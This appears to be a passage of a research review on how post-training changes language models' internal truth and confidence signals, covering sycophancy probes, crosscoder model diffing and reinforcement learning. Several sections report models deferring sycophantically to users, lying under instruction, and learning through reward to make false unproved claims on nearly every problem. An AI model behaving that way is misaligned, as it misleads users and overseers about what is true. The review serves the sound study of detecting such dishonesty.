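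The prompt format also matters. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tested six pairs of base and post-trained models on questions with a hint towards a wrong answer. With a chat template, four of the base models rarely answered correctly even without the hint, so they had few right answers to abandon. In this format, post-training seemed to increase sycophancy in four pairs. In plain text, which both versions could handle, the increase vanished or reversed in three of those four pairs. For four of the six pairs, post-training significantly reduced the share of right answers that models abandoned in plain text. For OLMo 2, it raised that share from 33 to 43 per cent.

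These results weaken the spectrum study's suggestion that the new geometry explains why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. When both are tested in the same format, chat models often aren't more sycophantic on questions with a stated hint. Yao and colleagues likewise found that every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The behaviour that mostly appeared after post-training was dropping an earlier answer because the user objected.

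### A stronger signal from the user

Post-training can still make the user's opinion more influential inside the network. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that early attention heads in Llama 8B carry the user's opinion to the last token, where it biases the later heads that retrieve the answer. Post-training barely changed the average effect of the later heads, which was 0.117 in the base model and 0.118 in the chat model, but the average for the ten strongest early heads rose from 0.051 to 0.116. Some of this increase may come from the prompt format, because the chat model was given its chat template and the base model was given plain text.

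Reinforcement learning seems to add to the effect. Gupta and colleagues compared DPO checkpoints from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 families with the final checkpoints, which were trained further with RLVR. In 12 of 13 tests, the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer more in the final checkpoint. In one model from each family, they then swapped the two checkpoints' attention patterns in six middle layers. For hints that stated the user's answer, the swap moved each checkpoint 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other's level.

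A stronger opinion signal could make a factual probe worse without changing the truth signal. If that signal had some component along the probe's direction and varied from prompt to prompt, it would add noise to the probe's scores. Doubling the spread of the scores would cut a gap of 0.91 standard deviations to about 0.46, close to the 0.43 in the 70B chat model. No experiment has yet tested this explanation.

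The basis for these effects may exist before post-training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes work that used a base model's activations to predict which answers its chat version would change in response to a hint.

### What a prompt can change by itself

Activations also depend on the prompt, even when the weights stay the same. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues gave chat models the same statements with an instruction to judge them truthfully, a neutral instruction, or an instruction to lie. Llama 8B's accuracy on simple statements was about 97 per cent with the truthful and neutral instructions and 10 per cent with the instruction to lie.

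The researchers then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each activation as a combination of a few learned features. The average features under the truthful and neutral instructions were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in every layer. The averages under the instruction to lie diverged sharply from these between layers 10 and 16 of 32. Because the averages combined true and false statements, this divergence may partly reflect the wording of the instruction, and it doesn't show that the direction between true and false had changed.

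Long and colleagues also found that probes could predict the answer "True" or "False" under all three instructions, and inferred that the factual signal was intact. But they applied the probes just before the model answered, so the probes could have picked up the answer it was about to give. They also trained separate probes for each instruction, so they couldn't show whether one direction kept its meaning across instructions.

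Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested this with a frozen probe. They trained it on right and wrong yes-or-no answers to basic questions in the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, then compared its scores for the right and wrong answers to each question. After a prompt declared an "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the wrong answers now scored higher than the right ones.

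Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data to make it less dependent on the answer the model was expected to give. They then replayed conversations that other models had written, including one in which a model claims to be conscious and one in which a model comes to describe itself as a god. The probe still ranked answers to basic science questions correctly, but it reversed its ranking for questions about the conversation's topic. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

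The spectrum study's sycophancy prompts contained an expert's biography and opinion, while its factual prompts contained only a request for a fact. Some of the distance between the two kinds of falsehood may therefore come from the prompts, and base and chat models may respond to a biography differently. A test that isolates the effect of post-training would give both models the same plain text with the same answers already filled in, on questions chosen without regard to which model gives in to the expert's opinion. Adding wrong answers after a biography that states no opinion would then show whether the probe fails specifically on sycophancy or on any wrong answer that follows a biography.

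## What do crosscoders find that is new in chat models?

A truth probe can find only a distinction that researchers have labelled in advance. Post-training might also create internal signals nobody thought to label, such as one for questions beyond the model's knowledge. *Model diffing* looks for such changes by comparing the activations of two models on the same text. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to a 2018 proposal by an OpenAI team and compare it to how programmers review only what has changed since the last version of their code.

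### Sparse autoencoders on base and chat models

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For each activation h, the encoder computes tens of thousands of numbers f_j, nearly all of them zero. The decoder gives each number its own direction d_j and rebuilds the activation as

h ≈ Σ f_j · d_j + b

where b is a fixed offset. Each number and its direction form a *latent*. Ideally, a latent stands for one recognisable concept, and researchers work out which by reading the texts on which it is most active.

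Lindsey and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which dictionaries of latents trained on a base model usually worked on its chat model too. If post-training had replaced the base model's concepts with new ones, these dictionaries would have described the chat model badly. In one experiment, researchers replaced the activations in a middle layer of Mistral-7B's chat model with a dictionary's reconstructions of them. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from 1.70 to 1.80 with the base model's dictionary and to 1.78 with the chat model's own. The base dictionary explained 61 per cent of the variance in the activations, compared with 69 per cent for the chat dictionary.

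These figures exclude activations with unusually large norms (fewer than 1 per cent), which the base dictionary couldn't reconstruct. Transfer also failed for the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount in post-training. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) later moved dictionaries between models of different sizes by first learning a map from one model's activations to the other's.

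Transfer shows that most of the base model's directions are still useful for describing the chat model, but it can't reveal new ones, because a new concept would only add to the unexplained variance. It is also insensitive to scale, because if post-training doubled a concept's strength, the encoder's output would roughly double and the reconstruction would be about as good as before.

### One dictionary for two models

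Lindsey and colleagues introduced the *crosscoder*, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single set of numbers:

f_j = max(0, e_j,base · h_base + e_j,chat · h_chat + c_j)

Here the vectors e and the offset c_j are learned weights. Two decoders then use the same numbers to rebuild each model's activation:

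h_base ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,base + b_base

h_chat ≈ Σ f_j · d_j,chat + b_chat

Each latent therefore has one level of activity but two directions. If only the chat model uses a concept, the latent is no help in rebuilding the base model's activations, and its base direction should shrink to zero. The lengths of the two directions thus indicate which model a latent belongs to. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

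Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

which is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 0.5 if both are equally long, and 1 if only the chat direction has any length. They call a latent *base-only* if it scores at most 0.1, *shared* if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and *chat-only* if it scores at least 0.9. A latent whose chat direction is twice as long as its base direction scores 0.75 and belongs to none of these groups.

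Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear clusters, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive cluster had between four and five thousand latents, most with no obvious meaning. A shared latent has a direction in each model, and the two directions were almost always closely aligned, but for a few thousand latents the alignment was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the chat model uses the old concepts behind these latents in a new way.

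Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often in unrelated contexts. They reproduced this in a simulation with known concepts, but only when the dictionary had too few latents. An exclusive latent reduces the error in only one model, while a shared one reduces it in both, so an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including. The researchers then gave about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents a lower sparsity penalty and identical directions in both models, so that these could absorb much of the activity common to both. Most of the exclusive latents then had a recognisable meaning, usually related to tool use or chatbot behaviour.

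### How old concepts come to look new

The original crosscoder uses an *L1 penalty* to keep its latents sparse. The penalty multiplies each latent's activity by the combined length of its two directions, so the full loss is

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ f_j · (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

where ĥ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Minder and colleagues showed that this loss can make a concept appear new in the chat model when the base model has it too.

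One cause is *complete shrinkage*. Suppose that whenever a latent is active, with f = 1, its concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and that λ is 0.6. If the base direction has length a, it contributes

(0.3 − a)² + 0.6a

to the loss. Reproducing the concept in full, with a = 0.3, costs 0.18, while leaving it out costs only 0.09, the lowest possible value. The base direction therefore shrinks to zero, while the chat direction settles at a length of 0.7. The latent scores 1 and counts as chat-only, although the true strengths would give a score of 0.85.

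*Latent decoupling* can also make a crosscoder show one concept disappearing and another emerging when nothing has changed. Suppose a concept has a strength of 2 and the same direction in both models. A shared latent with a direction of length 1 for each model incurs a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, in units of λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent together incur 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 and reconstruct both models' activations just as well. The loss is therefore the same, so the crosscoder may learn the two separate latents instead of the shared one.

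In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mostly active on different text. The chat model thus represented each of these concepts with the same direction as the base model but used it on different text, so the concepts themselves were not new.

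Minder and colleagues' remedy is *BatchTopK*, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of text, for example an average of 100 per token. It doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so a weak base direction isn't pushed to zero. It also discourages decoupling. If a concept occurs in both models on 80 tokens, only in the base model on 10 and only in the chat model on 10, two exclusive latents would each activate on 90 tokens, for a total of 180 activations. Adding a shared latent for the 80 common tokens reduces the total to 100, which leaves more activations for other concepts.

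However, BatchTopK favours shared latents. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes precedence over a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model. A weak but truly new concept may therefore get no latent of its own.

### Checking whether a latent is really new

To check whether a chat-only latent is really missing from the base model, Minder and colleagues use *latent scaling*. They take the latent's contribution to the chat model, f_j · d_j,chat, and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

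Σ ‖β · f_j(x) · d_j,chat − h_base(x)‖²

over many tokens x. They do the same for the chat model's activations and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the concept, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally.

Minder and colleagues also calculate one ratio for the crosscoder's reconstructions and another for what the reconstructions leave out, which is the error. In the shrinkage example, the base error contains the concept at 0.3 of its strength in the chat model, so the *error ratio* is 0.3. In the decoupling example, the base-only latent adds the whole concept to the base reconstruction, so the *reconstruction ratio* is 1. They call a latent *chat-specific* if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so neither example's latent qualifies.

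Their main experiment compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 of 26, using a crosscoder with 73,728 latents trained on web text and chats. They repeated it on two Llama pairs and on two models given further training in a narrow domain. The table shows how many latents appeared exclusive to the more heavily trained model, and how many of these failed the check. For these counts, a latent failed if its ratio was above 0.6, a more lenient limit than the one used to define chat-specific latents.

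| Trained model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: failed | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

So about two thirds of the apparently new latents in Gemma's L1 crosscoder were artefacts, and the number that survive depends heavily on the limit set for the two ratios. Only 201 have both ratios below 0.4, and only 13 below 0.2. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with both ratios below 0.2, more than twice its 134 chat-only latents. Some latents therefore meet the 0.2 limit even though their base direction is too long for them to count as chat-only, perhaps because it differs from their chat direction. Neither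 count reliably measures how many concepts post-training added.

Most of Gemma's latents were shared between the base and chat models, with 62,373 shared in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The base and chat directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 for 61 per cent of these, compared with 90 per cent of shared latents in the L1 crosscoder. This fits the success of frozen truth probes on chat models, but in the BatchTopK crosscoder, more than a third of the shared latents had directions that differed by about 26 degrees or more.

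The last row of the table compares a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output with the same model after long further training with reinforcement learning. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latent exclusive to the later version, and only two with both ratios below 0.4. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning added few new concepts, but it covers only one small model, and the method is biased toward shared latents, which could have hidden some new concepts.

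### How much of chat behaviour the latents explain

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents account for the difference between the two models' predictions. They used 512 exchanges with responses written by Gemma's chat model. At layer 13, they replaced the chat model's activation with the base model's and added the contributions of a chosen set of latents S:

h = h_base + Σ f_j · d_j,chat, summed over the latents in S

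They ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and used the KL divergence to measure how far its predictions were from normal.

Replacing the base model's whole reconstruction with that of the chat model closed 59 per cent of the gap over full responses, and 78 per cent over the second to tenth tokens, where the models differ most. The researchers then split the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ scores into two halves. In the early tokens, the higher-scoring half closed 50 per cent of the gap, and the lower-scoring half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the other, but ranking the latents by latent scaling did identify the important ones.

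The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the BatchTopK halves. As printed, the formula adds a latent's chat contribution without removing its base contribution. This would count part of the concept twice for latents that the base model also uses, which are more common in the lower half.

The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

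Much of the difference is concentrated in the chat template. About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder are active mainly on the template's markers. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the latents. Since chat templates also affect confidence, some of these latents might contribute to overconfidence. But the KL divergence can't show whether they do, because it measures every change in prediction, including changes in tone and format. The test also left out the first token of each response, where a model would answer "yes" to the Marie Curie question.

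### The latent for false information

Minder and colleagues interpreted the chat-only latents by reading texts that activated each one, forming a hypothesis and testing it on prompts they wrote. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, latent 14350 is active when the user states something false. Latent 62019 is similar but responds more strongly at the template markers, and it has the highest Δ score of the 134 chat-only latents. Other latents respond to requests for a summary, to jokes, to questions about the model's feelings and to several kinds of harmful request.

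The false-information latents are evidence that post-training changed how the model processes a user's mistakes, but not that it gave the model new knowledge of what is true. Base models already separate true statements from false ones, and a chat model could use the same knowledge to recognise a mistake and prepare to correct it. Post-training may have added the link between recognising a falsehood and responding to it.

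Latent 14350 may not be entirely new either, because its reconstruction ratio is 0.33. Minder and colleagues work through a simplified case in which a concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength. In that case, a ratio of 0.33 could mean that the base model has the concept at a third of its strength every time the latent is active, or at full strength a third of the time. Overlap with related concepts could also produce this ratio. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations.

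If the latent measured uncertainty, its activity would rise with the probability that a claim is false. It might then be much more active for "Paris is in China" than for a plausible mistake about a little-known river. Minder and colleagues didn't test this, and their description would also fit a latent that was equally active for both. The latent responds to the user's claims, not to the model's own answers.

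Latent 6583 is more relevant to the model's own ignorance because it responds to requests for information the model can't access. Its activity reached 52 when the user asked for the current gold price and 46 when the user asked about yesterday's baseball, but it was zero when the user asked what determines the gold price. The L1 crosscoder contained a similar latent, with an error ratio of 0.04 and a reconstruction ratio of 0.24, so this finding doesn't depend on the type of crosscoder.

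However, words such as "current" and "yesterday" are enough to identify these questions, so the latent could be responding to the wording without any estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly. Questions about the birthplaces of famous and obscure people would be a better test, because the wording is the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

The published steering experiments don't establish what these latents do, because they tested only two of the refusal latents. Adding one of those to a question about making cheese made the model refuse at first, but it then gave some general information. Steering with latent 6583 could show whether it makes the model admit ignorance, and whether it also lowers the probability the model assigns to its answer.

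### Comparing models from different developers

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared chat models with different architectures. Their crosscoder reserves a fixed share of its latents (5 per cent in the main runs) for only one of the two models and sets their directions in the other model to exactly zero. In a simulation with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, it recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

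The design fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance, so a direction of length zero is no longer evidence that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore checked separately whether the other model had the concept. They learned a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models along the corresponding directions and had another language model judge how similar the effects were.

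A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B found latents whose effects didn't transfer between the models, including one for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. A second comparison found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference the researchers hadn't known about. Most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied across five training runs with different settings or random starting points. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism latent in four, while narrower latents on Chinese politics appeared in only two or three.

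A concept can therefore be missing from one crosscoder's list simply because of how that crosscoder was trained. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation, not in what a model knows. Llama, for example, may know the party's positions without having a direction that matches Qwen's.

The new design may not solve the problems of comparing base and chat models. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features". Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had seen the same pattern, with nearly the same number of exclusive latents in both models and the interpretable ones active in similar contexts. They suggest that small changes in when a concept is active could make it look like two. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid learning a joint dictionary from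 scratch. They start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the autoencoder too, to see how its latents change.

### Changes that a crosscoder can miss or misread

A concept that the base model already represents can look new if post-training increases its scale. Suppose post-training multiplied the internal score for "yes" in the Curie example by 5.9, and one latent represented this score in both models. The latent's chat direction would be 5.9 times as long as its base direction, giving a Δ score of about 0.92, so it would count as chat-only. Its scaling ratio would be 1/5.9, or about 0.17, so it would also pass the check for chat-specific latents. If the score had only doubled, the latent would fall between the shared and chat-only groups. If the score had risen by 20 per cent, the latent would count as shared.

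The lengths of shared directions contain information about scale, but Minder and colleagues concentrated on the chat-only latents. They note that activations were generally larger in Gemma's chat model, which moved the scores of shared latents towards the chat side. This general increase needn't make a model more confident, because later layers normalise the activations they receive. To find a change that matters for confidence, researchers would have to check whether particular latents grew more than the activation as a whole.

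A frozen probe would detect a constant shift along the truth direction, but the shift would not appear in any crosscoder latent, because the decoder's offset b_chat could absorb all of it.

A crosscoder also has difficulty showing that a signal no longer ranks questions by difficulty, because each latent has one level of activity shared by both models. Suppose a signal for doubt has a strength of 1 on easy questions and 3 on hard ones in the base model, but 2 on both in the chat model. No single latent can reproduce both patterns. The crosscoder has to use additional latents or leave part of the signal in the reconstruction error, and either would be hard to recognise as a loss of information about difficulty.

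Sparsity creates a further problem. Only about 100 latents are active at each token, and a confidence signal might be present to some degree at every token. The crosscoder would have to use one of those latents for the signal every time, spread it over several, or leave it out. Directions that affect behaviour also don't always have a latent of their own. Jiralerspong and Bricken made Llama hallucinate by steering it along one direction, but that direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.26 with any of the 131,072 latents in their crosscoder.

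Each of these comparisons also covers only one layer. Minder and colleagues used a middle layer, as did Lindsey and colleagues for Claude. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, uses a single intermediate layer. Lindsey and colleagues did train a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, but not to compare it with a chat version. A crosscoder at Gemma's layer 13 would miss any change confined to later layers, such as entropy neurons becoming less active in the last layer.

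## What does reinforcement learning do to a signal that was there before it?

Most comparisons of base and chat models cover several stages of training. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers have to measure a signal just before it starts and again afterwards. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, did this with models that could increase their reward by making false claims. Ten of their models learned to make the same false claim on nearly every problem that allowed it. A probe fitted before this training still ranked the problems where the claim was true above those where it was false.

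### A reward for unproved claims

Each problem listed facts, rules and a goal in Datalog, a simple logic language. For example, if the facts are A and B, one rule derives C from A and B, and another derives D from C, then the goal D is derivable. If the last rule needs E instead of C, D is underivable because nothing derives E. Bottman and Oblomkov made each underivable problem by changing one such item in a derivable one, so both kinds had the same number of facts and rules and the same length.

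The model could answer "derivable" and give a proof, or answer "underivable" and list everything that follows from the facts. A program checked the proof or list.

| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| "Derivable" with a valid proof | 1 |
| "Derivable" without a valid proof | 0.6 |
| "Underivable" with a valid list | r, which varied between runs |
| "Underivable" without a valid list | 0 |

On an underivable problem, the answer "derivable" is false but always earns a reward of 0.6. The honest answer earns r, but only if its list is valid. The starting model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a chat model that Bottman and Oblomkov had tuned further on 11,700 solved problems. It answered almost all underivable problems honestly, and 77 per cent of its lists were valid. With r at 0.62, an honest answer earned 0.77 × 0.62, or about 0.48, on average.

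GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem, eight in this case, and reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If one of the eight is the false claim, its expected reward is 0.105 above the average, while that of each honest answer is 0.015 below. In one run with these rewards, the share of honest answers to new underivable problems fell from 95 per cent at step 10 to 12 per cent at step 30 and 1 per cent at step 40.

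The objective included a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, but its weight β was only 0.001, so it did almost nothing to limit the change. The formula for the optimal policy divides reward differences by β, so a difference of 0.12 would add 120 to the log-odds of the false claim.

Four of the ten collapsed models were trained with this kind of reward. The other six were trained with a control, the "lottery", which rewarded honest answers at random 77 per cent of the time, whether or not the list was valid. In all ten, the share of honest answers to underivable problems ended at 1 per cent or less.

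### The ranking survives but the cutoff fails

Suppose a probe gives derivable problems an average score of +2 and underivable ones −2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. With a cutoff of zero, it classifies about 98 per cent of each group correctly, and its AUROC is 0.998. Now suppose that training adds 3 to every score, so the averages become +5 and +1. The AUROC is still 0.998, because the order of the scores hasn't changed. But 84 per cent of the underivable problems now score above zero, so the probe classifies them as derivable. Moving the cutoff to 3 would restore the original accuracy. A probe refit after training would learn the new cutoff, so its accuracy would not reveal the shift.

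Bottman and Oblomkov's results look much like this. They fitted a logistic regression probe to the starting model's activations at the last token of the prompt, using 70 per cent of 800 problems and keeping the rest for testing. The probe worked best at layer 27 of 36, where it was 99 per cent accurate. They then applied it unchanged to the trained models and fitted new probes for comparison. The table shows some of their runs. The payoff ratio is the honest answer's average reward at the start of training divided by the false claim's reward of 0.6.

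| Reward and payoff ratio | Honest answers | Frozen probe, AUROC | Frozen probe, accuracy with old cutoff | Refit probe, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checker, 0.40 | 0% | 0.916 | 50.8% | 97.5% |
| Checker, 0.80 | 0% | 0.976 | 64.2% | 97.5% |
| Lottery, 0.95 | 1% | 0.987 | 72.5% | 97.9% |
| Checker, 0.93 | 35% | 0.999 | 87.1% | 98.3% |
| Checker, 0.95 | 68% | 0.998 | 91.2% | 97.9% |
| Checker, 3.00 | 100% | 1.000 | 99.2% | 99.6% |

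In the ten collapsed models, the frozen probe's AUROC was 0.92 to 0.99, but at its old cutoff it classified 55 to 98 per cent of the underivable problems as derivable. The underivable problems had average scores between +2 and +13 in these models, compared with −9 to −18 in the models that stayed honest. Derivable problems in the collapsed models still scored much higher, averaging +22 to +27.

The ranking got slightly worse in some models, unlike in the invented example, and it worsened most under the harshest reward. The choice of layer explains much of this, because a frozen probe at layer 25 had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every collapsed model. On harder problems, with three-level proofs instead of two-level ones, the probe was only 90 per cent accurate before training. Its AUROC ranged from 0.895 to 0.953 in the six models that collapsed on these problems.

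The shift could also reverse. The model in the fifth row of the table fell to 6 per cent honest answers at step 80 and recovered to 68 per cent by step 160, as its lists became valid more often. By then, the frozen probe was 91 per cent accurate again with its old cutoff.

### Why the shift counts against a readout-only change

The probe scores at layer 27 moved after training, which rules out the strict readout account for these models. If training had changed only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, the activations at that layer would have stayed the same, so the probe scores would have too, and the old cutoff would have worked as well as before. The change in scores also counts against a looser account in which only the last few layers changed, because nine layers follow layer 27.

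The two kinds of problem were still distinguishable, so the collapse didn't erase the information either. Training moved the underivable problems towards the "derivable" side before the readout, but they remained below the derivable ones.

Some of the push towards the false claim may arise later in the network. The model in the fourth row of the table answered "derivable" to 65 per cent of the underivable problems. Its frozen probe misclassified 12.9 per cent of all test problems, so if half the problems were underivable, the probe misclassified at most about 26 per cent of those. Either later layers added to the push, or part of it lay along a direction that the probe didn't measure. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could subtract the shift from a collapsed model's activations at layer 27 and count how many honest answers return.

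Bottman and Oblomkov's analysis of the gradients suggests why the ranking survived. They measured how much a training update on derivable problems changes the log-odds of the two answers on underivable ones. Before reinforcement learning, this effect was 1.03 times that of an update on other underivable problems. An update therefore moved the answer on both kinds of problem almost equally, as if it changed a single bias towards "derivable". Changing a shared bias preserves the ranking because it adds the same amount to the log-odds on every problem, as the constant 2 did in the Marie Curie example.

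The reward also put little pressure on the model to lose the distinction. Once all eight sampled answers to an underivable problem made the unproved claim, they all scored 0.6, so comparing them no longer updated the model. On derivable problems, a valid proof still scored higher than an unproved claim, so working out what follows from the facts was still rewarded. The signal's survival here is therefore weak evidence that it would survive a reward that made the distinction useless.

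It is also uncertain whether the probe, like others applied just before a model answers, detected the truth or the model's upcoming answer. The two nearly always matched in the starting model. Suppose the log-odds of "derivable" averaged +4 on derivable problems and −4 on underivable ones, and training added 7 to both. The model would then answer "derivable" almost every time, but its log-odds would still be much lower on the underivable problems. A probe that measured only these log-odds would give the results in the table.

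In that case, the truth would still be visible in the model's output probabilities, though not in its chosen answers. Calculating the AUROC of the answer's log-odds in the collapsed models would test this. A probe on earlier tokens, before the model is about to answer, would also help. The surviving AUROC doesn't show whether a shift in the score reflects a change in belief.

### Learning to claim ignorance

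The same kind of reward can affect how a model expresses uncertainty. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard benchmark. A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points. Answering with a probability c of being right earns c − (1 − c)λ on average, which is positive only if

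c > λ / (1 + λ)

The model was right about 70 per cent of the time, so with a penalty of λ = 2.34, answering and abstaining gave the same average reward. With a penalty four times as large, answering gave more reward than abstaining only if the model was right more than 90 per cent of the time. Two models trained with this larger penalty said "I don't know" to at least 99 per cent of new problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

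The model trained with a penalty of 1.25 times the break-even level abstained much more selectively, on 11 per cent of the problems that the starting model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1 per cent of the others. Its "I don't know" was therefore some guide to difficulty, while in the other two models it was almost none. The probe experiments covered only Datalog, so it isn't known whether the models that always abstained still represented which problems they could solve.

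There is some evidence that such a signal can survive supervised fine-tuning. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, Shi and colleagues found that fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to say "I don't know", but probes still separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Some of those probes came from the base model and worked unchanged on the fine-tuned model.

### Arithmetic errors over 13 checkpoints

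Bottman and Oblomkov chose a reward that could push a model away from the truth. RLVR usually rewards correct answers, which creates no obvious pressure to obscure what the model represents. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* tracked OLMo-2-1B through this kind of training at 13 checkpoints, from step 200 to step 2,600. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent over this period.

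The researchers took problems the model had solved correctly and planted an error in an early step. For example, a solution might multiply 6 apples by 7 boxes instead of 4, get 42 instead of 24, and use 42 in the next step. They had the model write the rest of the solution and trained a probe to tell the altered solutions from the originals. The probe read layer 11 of 16, at the number in the later step that depended on the error.

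For errors that consisted of adding 3 to a number, the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.798 and 0.840 at all 13 checkpoints. That range of 0.042 is slightly smaller than the margin of error of a single measurement, about 0.044. AUROC varied even less for the other two kinds of error, a swapped operation and a result off by some factor. At the embedding layer, before any attention, it was 0.498, so the probe couldn't detect the error from the number token alone.

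For one of the other two kinds of error, a straight line through the 13 checkpoints explained 34.5 per cent of the variation. If the checkpoints were independent measurements, a trend that strong would arise by chance only about 4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of change, because the researchers tested three kinds of error and the values spanned only 0.033. But it doesn't quite fit the paper's claim of no detectable drift.

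As a check on the method, the researchers also trained probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes did little better than chance at the earlier steps of the solution, but reached an AUROC of 0.93 at the answer token. The researchers concluded that RLVR changed the output and left the reasoning as it was.

The answer token is a position in the text, though, not a layer of the network. The researchers apparently took these activations from layer 11 too, which has five layers after it. If so, the result shows a change before the readout, at the position where the model gives its answer. Some of the difference may also come from the text, because each checkpoint wrote its own solutions. In a follow-up on five of the checkpoints, probes for the planted errors at the same token had a mean AUROC of 0.960 and varied by only 0.021, so the errors remained about as easy to detect despite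 any change there.

The follow-up also covered the embedding and all 16 layers. The AUROC peaked at 0.983 in layer 6, where it varied by 0.008 between checkpoints. In the last four layers it was lower and varied by 0.048 to 0.073. Only in layer 13 did the variation exceed twice the margin of error, and there was no consistent trend. This is at most a hint that later layers changed more.

At layer 11, the mean AUROC was about 0.1 higher in the follow-up than in the main analysis, which the paper attributes to a larger sample. The AUROC thus depended heavily on how much data the probes had, so it isn't a direct measure of how much information the activations contain.

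The researchers refitted the probes at every checkpoint, so the experiment tests only separability. A direction could have turned or a cutoff moved, as in the Datalog models, without affecting these results. Refitted probes can't show that an error probe trained on the base model would work at every checkpoint, although the paper suggests it should. Ravulapalli and Chadha's GRPO run is a counterexample for another kind of signal, because the frozen probe lost about twice as much accuracy as the refitted one.

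The first checkpoint also came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. In Datalog, the whole collapse took 40 steps, so an early change could have finished before the first measurement. And the probes detected a planted error in a written calculation, not the model's confidence in its own answer. That confidence could have become much less informative, as it did in some of the RLVR experiments described earlier, without any change in these AUROCs.

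### A direction that turns

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared the directions that separate reasoning problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B before and after GRPO. There were 200 questions of each kind, with similar lengths in both groups. At each of the model's 28 layers, Nabi calculated the direction as the difference between the two groups' average activations. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. The weight vectors of probes trained separately on the two models had nearly the same similarity, 0.445. The probes refit after GRPO still separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00.

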